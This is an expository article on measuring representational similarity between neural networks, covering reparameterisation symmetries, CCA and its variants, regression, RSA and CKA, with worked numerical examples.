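# Measuring whether two neural networks represent the same thing: CKA and other similarity measures, and what they ignore

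## What is compared, and why two networks share no coordinates

Each layer of a neural network consists of units called neurons. For each input, such as an image or a piece of text, every neuron produces one number, its activation. The activations of all the neurons in a layer make up the network's representation of that input at that layer. Representational similarity measures quantify how alike two representations are, whether they come from different networks or from two layers of the same one. Researchers use these measures to study how width, depth and training data affect what a network learns, and to compare artificial networks with brains. The measures also matter for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, because a finding about one model carries over to another only if the two are alike in the relevant respect.

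Outputs are easier to compare than hidden layers. If two classifiers sort images into the same ten classes, the third output stands for the same class in both (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, 2023). Hidden neurons have no such labels, which causes most of the difficulty in comparing networks.

### The activation matrix and the similarity matrix

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) uses the usual set-up. An activation matrix X records the responses of the p neurons in one layer to n inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. A second network, given the same inputs in the same order, yields a matrix Y with n rows and possibly a different number of columns. Row 17 of X corresponds to row 17 of Y because the same input produced both, but the columns of X and Y have no such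 correspondence.

Researchers normally center the matrix before comparing, by subtracting each column's mean over the n inputs. This removes any constant offset in a neuron's activation, which the next layer's biases could absorb anyway.

Multiplying X by its transpose gives the similarity matrix XXᵀ. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the activation vectors for inputs i and j. It is large and positive when the two vectors are large and point in the same direction, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The matrix has n rows and n columns, regardless of how many neurons the layer has. On the same 1,000 inputs, a layer of 512 neurons and a layer of 4,096 both give a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. The entries of the two matrices correspond because each entry refers to a pair of inputs, not to a neuron.

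### Why neuron 5 is not neuron 5

For an input row x, a layer with incoming weights W₁ and biases b₁ passes φ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ to the next layer, where φ is the activation function (a fixed nonlinear function applied to each neuron separately) and W₂ contains the next layer's weights. Exchanging neurons 5 and 12 by swapping columns 5 and 12 of W₁, the matching entries of b₁, and rows 5 and 12 of W₂ leaves every output unchanged. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways that all give the same function, and the random starting weights determine which ordering a training run ends up with. The correlation between neuron 5 of one network and neuron 5 of another therefore depends on arbitrary numbering.

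Networks with a common origin are the exception. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, trained pairs of image networks with the same frozen first few layers but different random initializations for the rest. Sharing two blocks was enough for the neurons in the two networks' later layers to line up much better.

Philosophers ran into this problem before most engineers did. Paul Churchland had proposed that two concepts are similar if they occupy nearby positions in a network's space of activations. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this can't be used to compare two minds until someone shows that their spaces have the same dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell (1998; journal version 2000), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the dimensions need not match if the points are the same distances apart. They trained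 small networks to sort 627 colour samples into five categories, using four different input codes, and correlated the distances between hidden activations. The correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same input code, and above 0.8 among networks with three of the four codes. Part of that agreement existed before training, because those three codes were already similar. The fourth code, a serial number for each sample, was nearly uncorrelated with the other three, but its networks were only somewhat less similar to the others, which is the more telling result. Neuroscientists had the same problem relating the units of a model to the channels of a brain scanner, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed the same solution in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, instead tried to match individual neurons across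 networks. Among four image classifiers that differed only in their random start, they found near-perfect counterparts for some neurons and none for others, so trained networks differ in more than the order of their neurons.

### Changes of weights that leave the function alone

A reparameterisation is a change of weights that leaves the network's input-output function unchanged. The simplest is reordering the neurons within a layer, and which others are possible depends on the architecture.

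**Rescaling a ReLU neuron.** The ReLU activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. Tripling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and dividing its outgoing weights by three therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, but makes that neuron's column of X three times as large. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies which invertible linear maps can pass through various activation functions in this way. For ReLU, the only such maps are reorderings of the neurons combined with positive rescalings of individual neurons. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output does not scale with its input, only reorderings are possible.

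Duplicating a neuron with its incoming weights and halving each copy's outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, whatever the activation function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the split can also be unequal in ReLU layers. A ReLU neuron with input z can be replaced by one with input αz and one with input (1−α)z, for any α between 0 and 1, and their outputs add up to the original. Networks that compute the same function can therefore have different numbers of columns in X. Duplication does change the similarity matrix, because the copied column enters every dot product twice, which has the same effect as scaling the original column by √2.

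**Changing coordinates in a linear layer.** If there is no activation function between the weight matrices W₁ and W₂, any invertible matrix Q and its inverse can be inserted between them without changing their product: (W₁Q)(Q⁻¹W₂) = W₁W₂. Q may rotate the activations, shear them, or stretch them a thousandfold in one direction. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) uses this freedom to reshape hidden activations almost arbitrarily without changing the outputs. Purely linear networks are mostly used for theory, but the same freedom exists inside transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer's attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, compute their attention scores from the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. An invertible change to one of these matrices leaves the head's behaviour the same if a change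 to the other cancels it.

**Rotating a transformer's residual stream.** The residual stream is the running vector to which every attention block and every feed-forward block of a transformer adds its output. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can rotate the whole stream without changing the model, provided that the normalisation between blocks is RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its length (up to a constant). The argument goes step by step:

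1. Multiply the embedding matrix, which turns words into vectors, by an orthogonal matrix Q. The stream now starts as XQ instead of X.
2. A rotation does not change lengths, so normalising XQ gives the normalised X, times Q.
3. Multiply each block's input weights by Qᵀ on the left. This cancels the Q, and the block receives the numbers it received before.
4. Multiply each block's output weights (and output biases) by Q, so that what the block adds is rotated like the stream it is added to.
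5. Cancel the last Q in the output head, which turns the final vector into predictions.

The same Q has to serve every layer, because all of them add into one stream; *ARO* (2026) describes this as a coupling across the entire network. RMSNorm usually has a learned gain for each coordinate, and unequal gains would break step 2, so they are first multiplied into the weights that follow. LayerNorm, an older normalisation, also subtracts the average over coordinates, which singles out one direction. Ashkboos and colleagues fold that subtraction into the preceding weights, which converts the network to the RMSNorm form. They then used the freedom to choose Q to compress models: they rotated the activations between blocks to line up with their directions of greatest variance and removed the directions with the least. For LLAMA-2 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, this removed up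 to 25% of the parameters and kept 99% of the performance on tasks without further training.

The function a network computes does not determine the coordinates of its residual stream, but training may still favor some coordinates over others. Brown and colleagues cite earlier evidence of unusually large activations on single coordinates of the stream. The function does not require these, since a rotated copy of the network without them would produce the same text.

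### Rotation and the ReLU

Rotations are generally not harmless in a ReLU layer. Suppose two inputs reach a pair of ReLU neurons as (1, 1) and (2, 2). The neurons pass both on unchanged. If the incoming values are first rotated by 180 degrees, they become (−1, −1) and (−2, −2), and the ReLU turns both into (0, 0), so no later layer can tell the two inputs apart.

Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional image classifier. They transformed one layer just before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy when the transformation was a random reordering with positive rescaling than when it was a random rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated, froze and retrained one layer after another. Their network lost about as much accuracy as it would have if the frozen layers had random, untrained weights.

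Kornblith and colleagues, taking up a point from earlier work, observe that if activations X feed into a layer with weights W, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible A, leaves the next layer's input unchanged. Later layers could therefore make equally good use of XA. This does not show that the two networks are the same network in different coordinates, because the earlier layers may be unable to produce XA. If X comes out of a ReLU, there is in general no setting of the earlier weights that would do so.

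### What a measure can ignore, from narrow to wide

A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to either activation matrix leaves the score unchanged. The main classes of transformation are nested, each containing the one before.

| Class | Effect on X | What survives | Where it is an exact reparameterisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | permutes the columns | each neuron's activations | any layer with a neuron-by-neuron activation function |
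| Orthogonal | XQ, with QᵀQ = I | all distances and angles between inputs | linear layers; the residual stream under RMSNorm |
| Invertible linear | XA, with A invertible | whatever a linear readout can recover | linear layers |
| Any invertible map | each row goes through a one-to-one function | which inputs the layer tells apart | none in general |

Isotropic scaling multiplies all activations by the same factor. It is an invertible linear map but not an orthogonal one, and most measures are also invariant to it.

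Measures further down the table detect fewer differences, and those at the bottom detect very little. If a measure is invariant to a class of transformations, two representations that differ only by a member of that class get the same score as two identical ones, however much data is used. Suppose two networks each give 1,000 different inputs 1,000 different activation vectors. Some one-to-one function then maps the first set of vectors onto the second, so a measure that ignores all such functions must score the two networks as identical, whatever they have learned. Kornblith and colleagues reject mutual information, a general measure of statistical dependence, for a closely related reason.

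For ReLU layers, no invariance in the chain achieves the obvious goal of ignoring reparameterisations and nothing else. A measure that ignores rotations ignores something that would change a ReLU network's function, yet its score changes when someone rescales a single neuron, which leaves the function unchanged. Ignoring these rescalings as well makes the measure too permissive, because, as Kornblith and colleagues note, any invertible linear map can be built from rotations and rescalings of single neurons. A measure that ignores both therefore ignores all invertible linear maps. Godfrey and colleagues have built variants of two common measures for ReLU networks.

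Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore only orthogonal maps and isotropic scaling, and they base this more on training than on function. With the usual random starting weights, which favour no direction, a fixed rotation of a layer's activations doesn't change the distribution of training runs, but stretching some directions more than others does. They also found that networks from different random starts develop similar directions of large variance, so the relative variance of directions seems to carry information worth keeping. This is a reasonable case for a default, though it does not make a rotated ReLU layer equivalent to the original.

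### Four inputs and two neurons

A layer with two neurons and four inputs can illustrate the classes. The first neuron separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4. The second separates inputs 1 and 3 from inputs 2 and 4, half as strongly. X holds these activations. R is X rotated by 45 degrees, E is X with its first column halved, and T is X with its second column deleted.

| Input | X | R | E | T |
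|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2.12, 0.71) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | (−2.12, −0.71) | (−1, 1) | −2 |
| 4 | (−2, −1) | (−0.71, −2.12) | (−1, −1) | −2 |

All columns have mean zero, so the matrices are already centered. The first row of XXᵀ is 5, 3, −3, −5, so input 1 is most similar to itself, fairly similar to input 2, and opposite to input 4. R has the same similarity matrix, although each of its neurons mixes the two distinctions that separate neurons encode in X.

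R differs from X by an orthogonal map. It could be the same network in other coordinates if the layer is linear or belongs to a residual stream under RMSNorm, but in general not if it is a ReLU layer. With E it is the other way round for two of these cases. Uncentered ReLU activations of (4, 2), (4, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0) give X after centering, and halving the first neuron while doubling its outgoing weights gives E with the function intact. In a residual stream the same halving would change the lengths by which RMSNorm divides, and with them the function. (In a linear layer both changes are harmless.)

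T is in none of the classes because inputs 1 and 2 have become identical, and no map can separate them again. But if the later layers give the second neuron zero weight, the network computes the same outputs from T as from X.

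## Measures that ignore every invertible linear map

X, R and E in the example differ only by invertible linear maps. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method Harold Hotelling published in 1936, gives a perfect score to any two representations related this way.

### How CCA works

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes a weighted sum of the neurons in X and another of the neurons in Y, each giving one number per input. It chooses the weights that make these two lists of numbers correlate most, and that correlation is the first canonical correlation. It then finds the next most correlated pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own layer, and continues until no further uncorrelated sum can be formed from the narrower layer.

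1. Replace the columns of X with orthonormal ones, meaning columns of length one at right angles to each other, from which every column of X can still be built. One choice is Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2). Do the same for Y.
2. Compute Q_YᵀQ_X. Each entry is the correlation between a new column of Y and a new column of X.
3. Take the singular values of this matrix, the factors by which it stretches space along its own perpendicular axes. They are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, each between 0 and 1.
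4. Average the correlations, or their squares, over the number of neurons in the narrower layer.

The invariance comes from step 1. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats each neuron as a vector with one entry per input, and a layer as the set of all vectors that weighted sums of its neurons can produce. An invertible linear map changes the neurons but not this set. The orthonormal columns before and after the map therefore differ by at most a rotation or reflection, which doesn't change the singular values.

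In the example, the columns of X are already perpendicular, with lengths 4 and 2. Dividing by these lengths gives (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). E gives the same two columns and R gives a rotated pair, so both have canonical correlations of 1 and 1 with X. T has a single neuron, which correlates perfectly with the first neuron of X. Since step 4 divides by the narrower width, T also scores 1, although its neuron has the same value for inputs 1 and 2.

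### SVCCA and projection weighting

A plain average of the CCA correlations counts every direction equally, including those along which the activations hardly vary. Raghu and colleagues illustrate this with a 50-dimensional layer and two 200-dimensional layers that both contain its 50 dimensions. The other 150 dimensions are noise in one wide layer and useful signal in the other, but CCA gives the same correlations when each is compared with the small layer.

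Their remedy, SVCCA, first finds each layer's principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. It keeps just enough of them to explain 99% of the variance, then applies CCA to the components it kept.

SVCCA's cut makes its score depend on scale. Let G be a layer with activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) for the four inputs. Its first neuron makes the same distinction as the first neuron of X, and its second makes one that X lacks. The canonical correlations between X and G are 1 and 0, so both CCA and SVCCA give 0.5. Now divide the second neuron of X by 100. CCA still gives 0.5, but SVCCA drops that neuron, finds a perfect match for the remaining one, and gives 1. Kornblith and colleagues note that SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the retained subspace stays the same. In Raghu and colleagues' networks, batch normalisation, which rescales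 each channel of a layer separately, slightly lowered the SVCCA similarity between a layer and its rescaled copy.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, kept all the directions but weighted them. They had compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable, while the 100 least settled kept drifting, which suggests that the network doesn't need the latter for its task. Projection-weighted CCA weights the i-th canonical correlation by αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|, where hᵢ is the i-th canonical direction in X (as a vector over inputs) and xⱼ is the j-th neuron. A direction counts for more if the neurons of X have large components along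 it.

In an artificial test with 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs, two layers shared a signal in some dimensions and had independent, weaker noise in the rest. As the signal took up fewer dimensions, the plain mean fell sharply, the weighted mean barely changed, and SVCCA fell by an amount in between. On real networks, Morcos and colleagues compared groups of five image classifiers trained on either correct or shuffled labels. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were much more similar to each other than the networks that had to memorise shuffled labels were. Cosine and Euclidean distances between the raw activations did not show this difference.

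The weighting loses more of the invariance than the 99% cut does. With X as the reference, the shared direction in G gets weight 4 and the other gets weight 2, so the score is 0.67. With E as the reference, both get weight 2 and the score is 0.5, although E is only a rescaled X. The score is also asymmetric, because taking the weights from G instead of X gives 0.5. Even rotating X can change the score, because a sum of absolute values, unlike a sum of squares, depends on the choice of axes.

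### Linear regression

Replacing the absolute values in these weights with squares, and squaring the canonical correlations, gives a more familiar measure. Kornblith and colleagues prove that the result is the R² of a linear regression, the share of the variance in X that the best linear prediction from Y explains:

R² = ‖Q_YᵀX‖² / ‖X‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Multiplying X by Q_Yᵀ keeps only the part of each X neuron's activations that a weighted sum of Y's neurons can reproduce.

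The total for X is 20, with 16 from the first neuron and 4 from the second. R and E can reproduce both neurons exactly, so they score 1. T can reproduce only the first, so it scores 16/20 = 0.8. In the other direction, X predicts T perfectly. This asymmetry indicates which of two layers contains the other.

The table adds a layer H that shares only the weaker distinction of X. Its second neuron is the same as G's.

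| Layer compared with X | CCA (mean) | Projection-weighted CCA, weights from X | R², X predicted from the layer | R², the layer predicted from X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (rotated) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E (first neuron halved) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T (second neuron deleted) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| G (shares the stronger distinction) | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| H (shares the weaker distinction) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

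Regression ignores invertible linear maps of the predicting layer but not of the predicted layer. Stretching the predicted layer changes how much each of its neurons contributes to the total, which is why T explains 80% of X but only 50% of E.

Neuroscientists call this use of regression linear predictivity. They fit the response of each recorded brain cell or site as a weighted sum of the activations in a network layer, then measure how well the fit predicts responses to images not used for fitting. The asymmetry is useful here because a model of one brain area may contain features that the recorded cells lack. High predictivity shows that a linear map can recover the responses from the layer, but not that the layer and the brain area compute them in the same way.

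### The case for this invariance

The usual argument for ignoring invertible linear maps is that a change in the next layer's weights can undo them. For this reason, Morcos and colleagues consider CCA especially well suited to neural networks.

Measures without this invariance can report differences that have no effect on the output. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes an experiment with networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The experiment applied linear maps to the representations without changing the network's function. The more unevenly a map stretched the space, the more the cosine similarities between inputs changed and the fewer inputs kept their nearest neighbours. The paper also considers whitening, which rescales a representation so that it varies equally in all directions, as a way to choose one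 standard set of coordinates. In a test on images of digits, the variances ran from about 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and were all close to 1 afterwards. Step 1 of CCA is the same operation, apart from a constant factor.

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) uses the mean canonical correlation to test whether two trained networks have learned the same representation up to a linear map. A measure that penalised stretching would be unsuitable for this test, because a linear map can stretch a representation.

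### Why every such measure fails on wide layers

*On Linear Identifiability* also warns that random noise dimensions can produce spuriously high correlations, whereas Morcos and colleagues expected noise to make the mean correlation too low. Both can happen, depending on the number of inputs. Unrelated noise directions have correlations near zero when there are many inputs, which lowers the mean, but when there are few, CCA has enough free weights to line up one layer's noise with the other's.

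Kornblith and colleagues proved what happens at the extreme. Let X and Y be two activation matrices with n inputs and p neurons, where p is at least n, and let both have rank n, meaning that no input's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others. Let s be any similarity measure that ignores invertible linear maps of its first argument. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z. The proof is short:

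1. Add p − n rows to X so that it becomes a square, invertible matrix X′. Do the same with Y to get Y′.
2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. As a product of invertible matrices, A is invertible.
3. Then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation are XA = Y.
4. Since s ignores A, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

With at least n dimensions, an invertible linear map can move n independent activation vectors to any other n independent positions. A measure that ignores all such maps therefore gives a trained layer the same score as random numbers, whatever the network has learned.

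Centering lowers the threshold to n − 1 independent neurons, because the rows of a centered matrix add up to zero, which limits its rank to n − 1. The threshold in the example is therefore three, and if X and G each gain a third neuron that their first two can't reproduce, their CCA score rises from 0.5 to 1, whatever the new neurons respond to. Regression fails in the same way when the predicting layer is this wide, because it can fit any target perfectly. Scoring the predictions on new inputs, as neuroscientists do, shows whether the fit generalizes.

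Some layers have more neurons than the training set has examples. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, has 98,304 neurons if it has 96 channels on a 32-by-32 grid. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural that a similarity measure could need more examples than training did.

### What the scale of directions tells

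Their other objection, which would hold even with unlimited data, is that a measure ignoring every invertible linear map can't distinguish a match in the directions with the most variance from a match in those with the least. For example, CCA gives both G and H a score of 0.5, even though G shares the distinction that accounts for 80% of the variance in X and H shares the one that accounts for 20%.

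Kornblith and colleagues argue that ignoring every invertible linear map discards real information. In a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the input varies most, which is one reason stretching a layer affects training. Distances between activations depend mainly on the directions in which the activations vary most, and engineers have successfully used these distances to judge whether two images look alike. In transformers trained to translate English into German, the attention and feed-forward blocks differed consistently across networks in the scale of their features, but CCA could not detect this difference.

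However, a direction with small variance can still have a large influence, because larger outgoing weights can make up for smaller activations in a linear or ReLU layer. The scale of a direction is therefore good evidence about how training usually turns out, but weaker evidence about what the network uses. Ignoring scale is a drawback of CCA as a general-purpose measure, but it matters little when the question is whether two layers are linearly related.

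### Ways round the width problem, and their costs

The most direct solution is to use more inputs. This is easy with language models, where every token (a word or part of a word) can serve as an input. The 3,000 sentences that Kornblith and colleagues used for their transformers gave 75,804 rows. For convolutional layers, Raghu and colleagues count every position in every image as a separate input. With 10,000 images, the layer described above then has about 10 million rows and 96 columns, instead of 10,000 rows and 98,304 columns. But this requires the positions in the two layers to correspond, so Raghu and colleagues recommend it only for comparing versions of the same layer. The measure is also then invariant only to maps that mix channels in the same way at every position. Morcos and colleagues instead averaged each channel over all positions, which loses where in the image a feature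 occurred. Using more inputs does not address the objection from scale.

Another solution is to reduce the number of dimensions, as SVCCA does. There is some evidence that this loses little that matters. When Raghu and colleagues restricted a layer of 512 neurons to the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest, the network stayed nearly as accurate. But SVCCA depends on scale and on a threshold that someone has to choose. Kornblith and colleagues tried thresholds from 50% to 99% on convolutional networks, and SVCCA did not reliably match corresponding layers at any of them. Plain CCA also did poorly on this test. SVCCA is still in use, and *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) lists it among the scores that researchers commonly use to predict how well training on one task will transfer to another. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, includes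 SVCCA, projection-weighted CCA and linear regression but not plain CCA.

Regularisation is a more gradual version of the same idea. Ridge CCA adds a constant κ to the variances before step 1 divides them out, so a direction with sum of squares λ counts for λ/(λ + κ) instead of 1. With κ = 1, the two directions of X count for 0.94 and 0.80. If we divide the second neuron by 100, its direction counts for only 0.0004. This reduces the influence of noise directions, but also of any faint direction that a later layer amplifies. Choosing κ by testing on held-out data takes a lot of computation, and Kornblith and colleagues add that the resulting estimate depends on the sample size and that regularisation makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous.

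*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes a measure that gradually loses its invariance to invertible linear maps as a parameter α goes from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the measure is plain CCA and ignores every invertible linear map. At α = 1 it aligns one layer with the other using only the best rotation or reflection, so every difference in stretching counts.

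## Measures built on pairwise similarities, RSA and CKA

CCA and regression fit a linear map between two layers, and when the layers are wide, a perfect map exists even if the layers are unrelated. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoid this problem because they fit no map. Both methods build a table for each network of how similar its representations of every pair of inputs are, then measure how well the two tables agree.

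### Representational similarity analysis

RSA comes from neuroscience, where one of the two systems is usually a brain region. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe three steps:

1. Present the same n inputs to both systems and record the activation vectors. Within each system, compute the dissimilarity of the vectors for every pair of inputs. The results fill an n-by-n table, the representational dissimilarity matrix, with zeros on its diagonal.
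2. List the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal in a fixed order, and correlate one system's list with the other's.
3. Test whether the correlation could be due to chance, for example by shuffling the input labels of one table many times and recomputing it.

For 92 images, the table from the human inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, has two main clusters, one of animate and one of inanimate things. Human and animal faces form a smaller cluster within the animate one. The same kind of table can be built from a hidden layer or from people's judgements of how different two pictures look, which allowed *Representational similarity analysis* to relate brain scans of two visual areas to computational models.

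The choice of dissimilarity in step 1 determines what RSA ignores. As Klabunde and colleagues point out, a transformation that leaves the table unchanged also leaves the score unchanged. Rotation does not change Euclidean distance. Correlation distance, another popular choice, is one minus the correlation between two inputs' activation vectors, computed across neurons. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, but rotation can change it. This is because computing the correlation subtracts each vector's average over neurons, which removes its component along one fixed direction of activation space (as LayerNorm does). In the example, the correlation distance between inputs 1 and 2 is 0 in X but 2, the largest possible value, in the rotated copy R.

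In step 2, Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the dissimilarities. A brain scanner may distort the dissimilarities in a nonlinear way, and their order is the part most likely to survive. The price is a coarser score. For the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4, the squared distances are:

- X: 4, 16, 20, 20, 16, 4
- E: 4, 4, 8, 8, 4, 4
- T: 0, 16, 16, 16, 16, 0

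Spearman's rank correlation with X is 0.87 for both E and T. E loses the difference between the distances 4 and 16, and T loses the smaller difference between 16 and 20, but both losses lower the rank correlation by the same amount.

Measurement noise in brain data also makes identical activity patterns look different, so estimated distances come out too large, and by different amounts if the noise differs between inputs. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, simulated pure noise that was slightly correlated between neighbouring conditions. Correlating the dissimilarity tables favoured one of two models in 76.8% of the simulated datasets, although neither model was true. The preference disappeared when they calculated distances by multiplying pattern differences from separate measurement runs,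 whose noise is independent. Comparisons between two artificial networks rarely need this correction, because a trained network normally gives the same activations each time it receives the same input.

### Linear CKA

CKA replaces distances with dot products and the correlation with a cosine. In its simplest version, linear CKA, the calculation is:

1. Center the columns of X and Y.
2. Form the similarity matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ.
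3. Treat each matrix as one long list of n² numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the lists. That is, multiply matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) traces CKA to work on kernel methods in machine learning. Cristianini and colleagues defined the uncentered cosine, and Cortes and colleagues showed that centering is important. Linear CKA is identical to the RV coefficient, which statisticians have used since 1976.

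Centering makes a large difference in the example. Layer H shares only the weaker distinction of X, and its linear CKA with X is 0.17. If the activations are all zero or positive, as after a ReLU, X could come from (4, 2), (4, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0) and H from (2, 2), (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2). The cosine without centering would then be 0.47. The increase comes from the average activations, which do not reflect how either layer separates the inputs.

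Step 3 has an equivalent form that uses neurons instead of inputs. The sum of the products of matching entries is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of XXᵀYYᵀ. Moving the last factor of a product to the front does not change its trace, so

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖²

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same step with Y replaced by X shows that ‖XXᵀ‖ = ‖XᵀX‖. Therefore

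CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX is the covariance between one neuron of Y and one neuron of X, multiplied by n − 1. Summing the squares of these entries gives the same number as comparing the two networks on all pairs of inputs, and often takes far less computation. For the 75,804 tokens in Kornblith and colleagues' transformer test, XXᵀ would have 5.7 billion entries, while YᵀX would have 262,144 if both layers have 512 neurons.

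The formula also shows which transformations drop out:

- **Rotation.** Replacing X with XQ turns YᵀX into YᵀXQ. An orthogonal Q changes the direction of each row but not its length, so the sum of squares stays the same. XᵀX becomes QᵀXᵀXQ, whose norm is unchanged for the same reason.
- **Isotropic scaling.** Multiplying X by c multiplies both the numerator and ‖XᵀX‖ by c², which cancels.
- **Uneven stretching.** A map that stretches some directions more than others generally changes the numerator and the denominator by different factors, so the score changes.

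Linear CKA is 0 if every neuron of X is uncorrelated with every neuron of Y. It is 1 only if the centered similarity matrices are proportional, which means one layer is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other, apart from neurons that never vary. The proof that CCA fails on wide layers does not apply to CKA, but CKA is also too high when there are few inputs.

In the example, XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √272 ≈ 16.49. EᵀE is also diagonal, with entries 4 and 4 and norm √32 ≈ 5.66. EᵀX is diagonal with entries 8 and 4, whose squares sum to 80, so E scores 80/(16.49 × 5.66) = 0.857. T, which has a single neuron, scores 256/(16 × 16.49) = 0.970, and R scores 1.

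### CCA weighted by variance

Kornblith and colleagues rewrite linear CKA in terms of the principal components of each layer. Let uᵢ be the i-th principal component of X as a vector of length one over the inputs, and λᵢ the sum of squared activations along it, which is proportional to its variance. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Then

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

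The mean squared canonical correlation is Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² divided by the number of neurons in the narrower layer. CCA weights every overlap between directions equally, whereas CKA weights each overlap by the variance along both directions. Ridge CCA lies between the two. As its constant κ grows, the weight λ/(λ + κ) becomes proportional to λ, and the measure, suitably normalised, becomes linear CKA.

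This weighting separates G from H, which CCA scores equally at 0.5. G shares with X a direction with λ = 16, and its CKA score is 0.69. H shares a direction with λ = 4, and its CKA score is 0.17.

Because CKA multiplies variances, low-variance directions have less influence on the score than their share of the variance suggests. The second neuron of X has 20% of the variance but contributes only 16 of the 272 in ‖XᵀX‖², about 6%. T therefore scores 0.970 even though it gives inputs 1 and 2 identical activations, while E, which gives all four inputs different activations, scores only 0.857. For the same reason, a few high-variance directions or unusual inputs can dominate the score.

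### HSIC and the RBF kernel

The numerator of CKA is a special case of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. HSIC allows other similarity functions in place of the dot product. These functions, called kernels, act as dot products in some other space, which may have infinitely many dimensions. If K and L are the tables of kernel values for the two networks, then

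HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

Here H = I − 11ᵀ/n, where 1 is a column of n ones. Multiplying a table by H on both sides removes its row and column means. The division in the second formula makes the score independent of the overall scale of the kernel values.

HSIC detects only linear relations when its kernel is the dot product. Suppose two networks each have a single neuron, and for the same three inputs the first neuron's activations are −1, 0 and 1 and the second's are 1, −2 and 1. The second activation is a function of the first (y = 3x² − 2), but the two are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0.

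The most common nonlinear choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The RBF kernel equals 1 for two identical activation vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls, so a small σ makes the score depend mainly on which inputs are close together. In the three-input example, setting σ to each network's median distance gives a CKA of 0.26. Kornblith and colleagues also set σ to a fraction of the median distance, which keeps the score invariant to isotropic scaling.

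"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" reports that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of its experiments. Alvarez proved that RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the kernel's bandwidth σ grows, which explains part of this similarity. When σ is large, the kernel is close to 1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2σ²). Centering removes the 1 and leaves the squared distances, which once centered contain the same information as the dot products.

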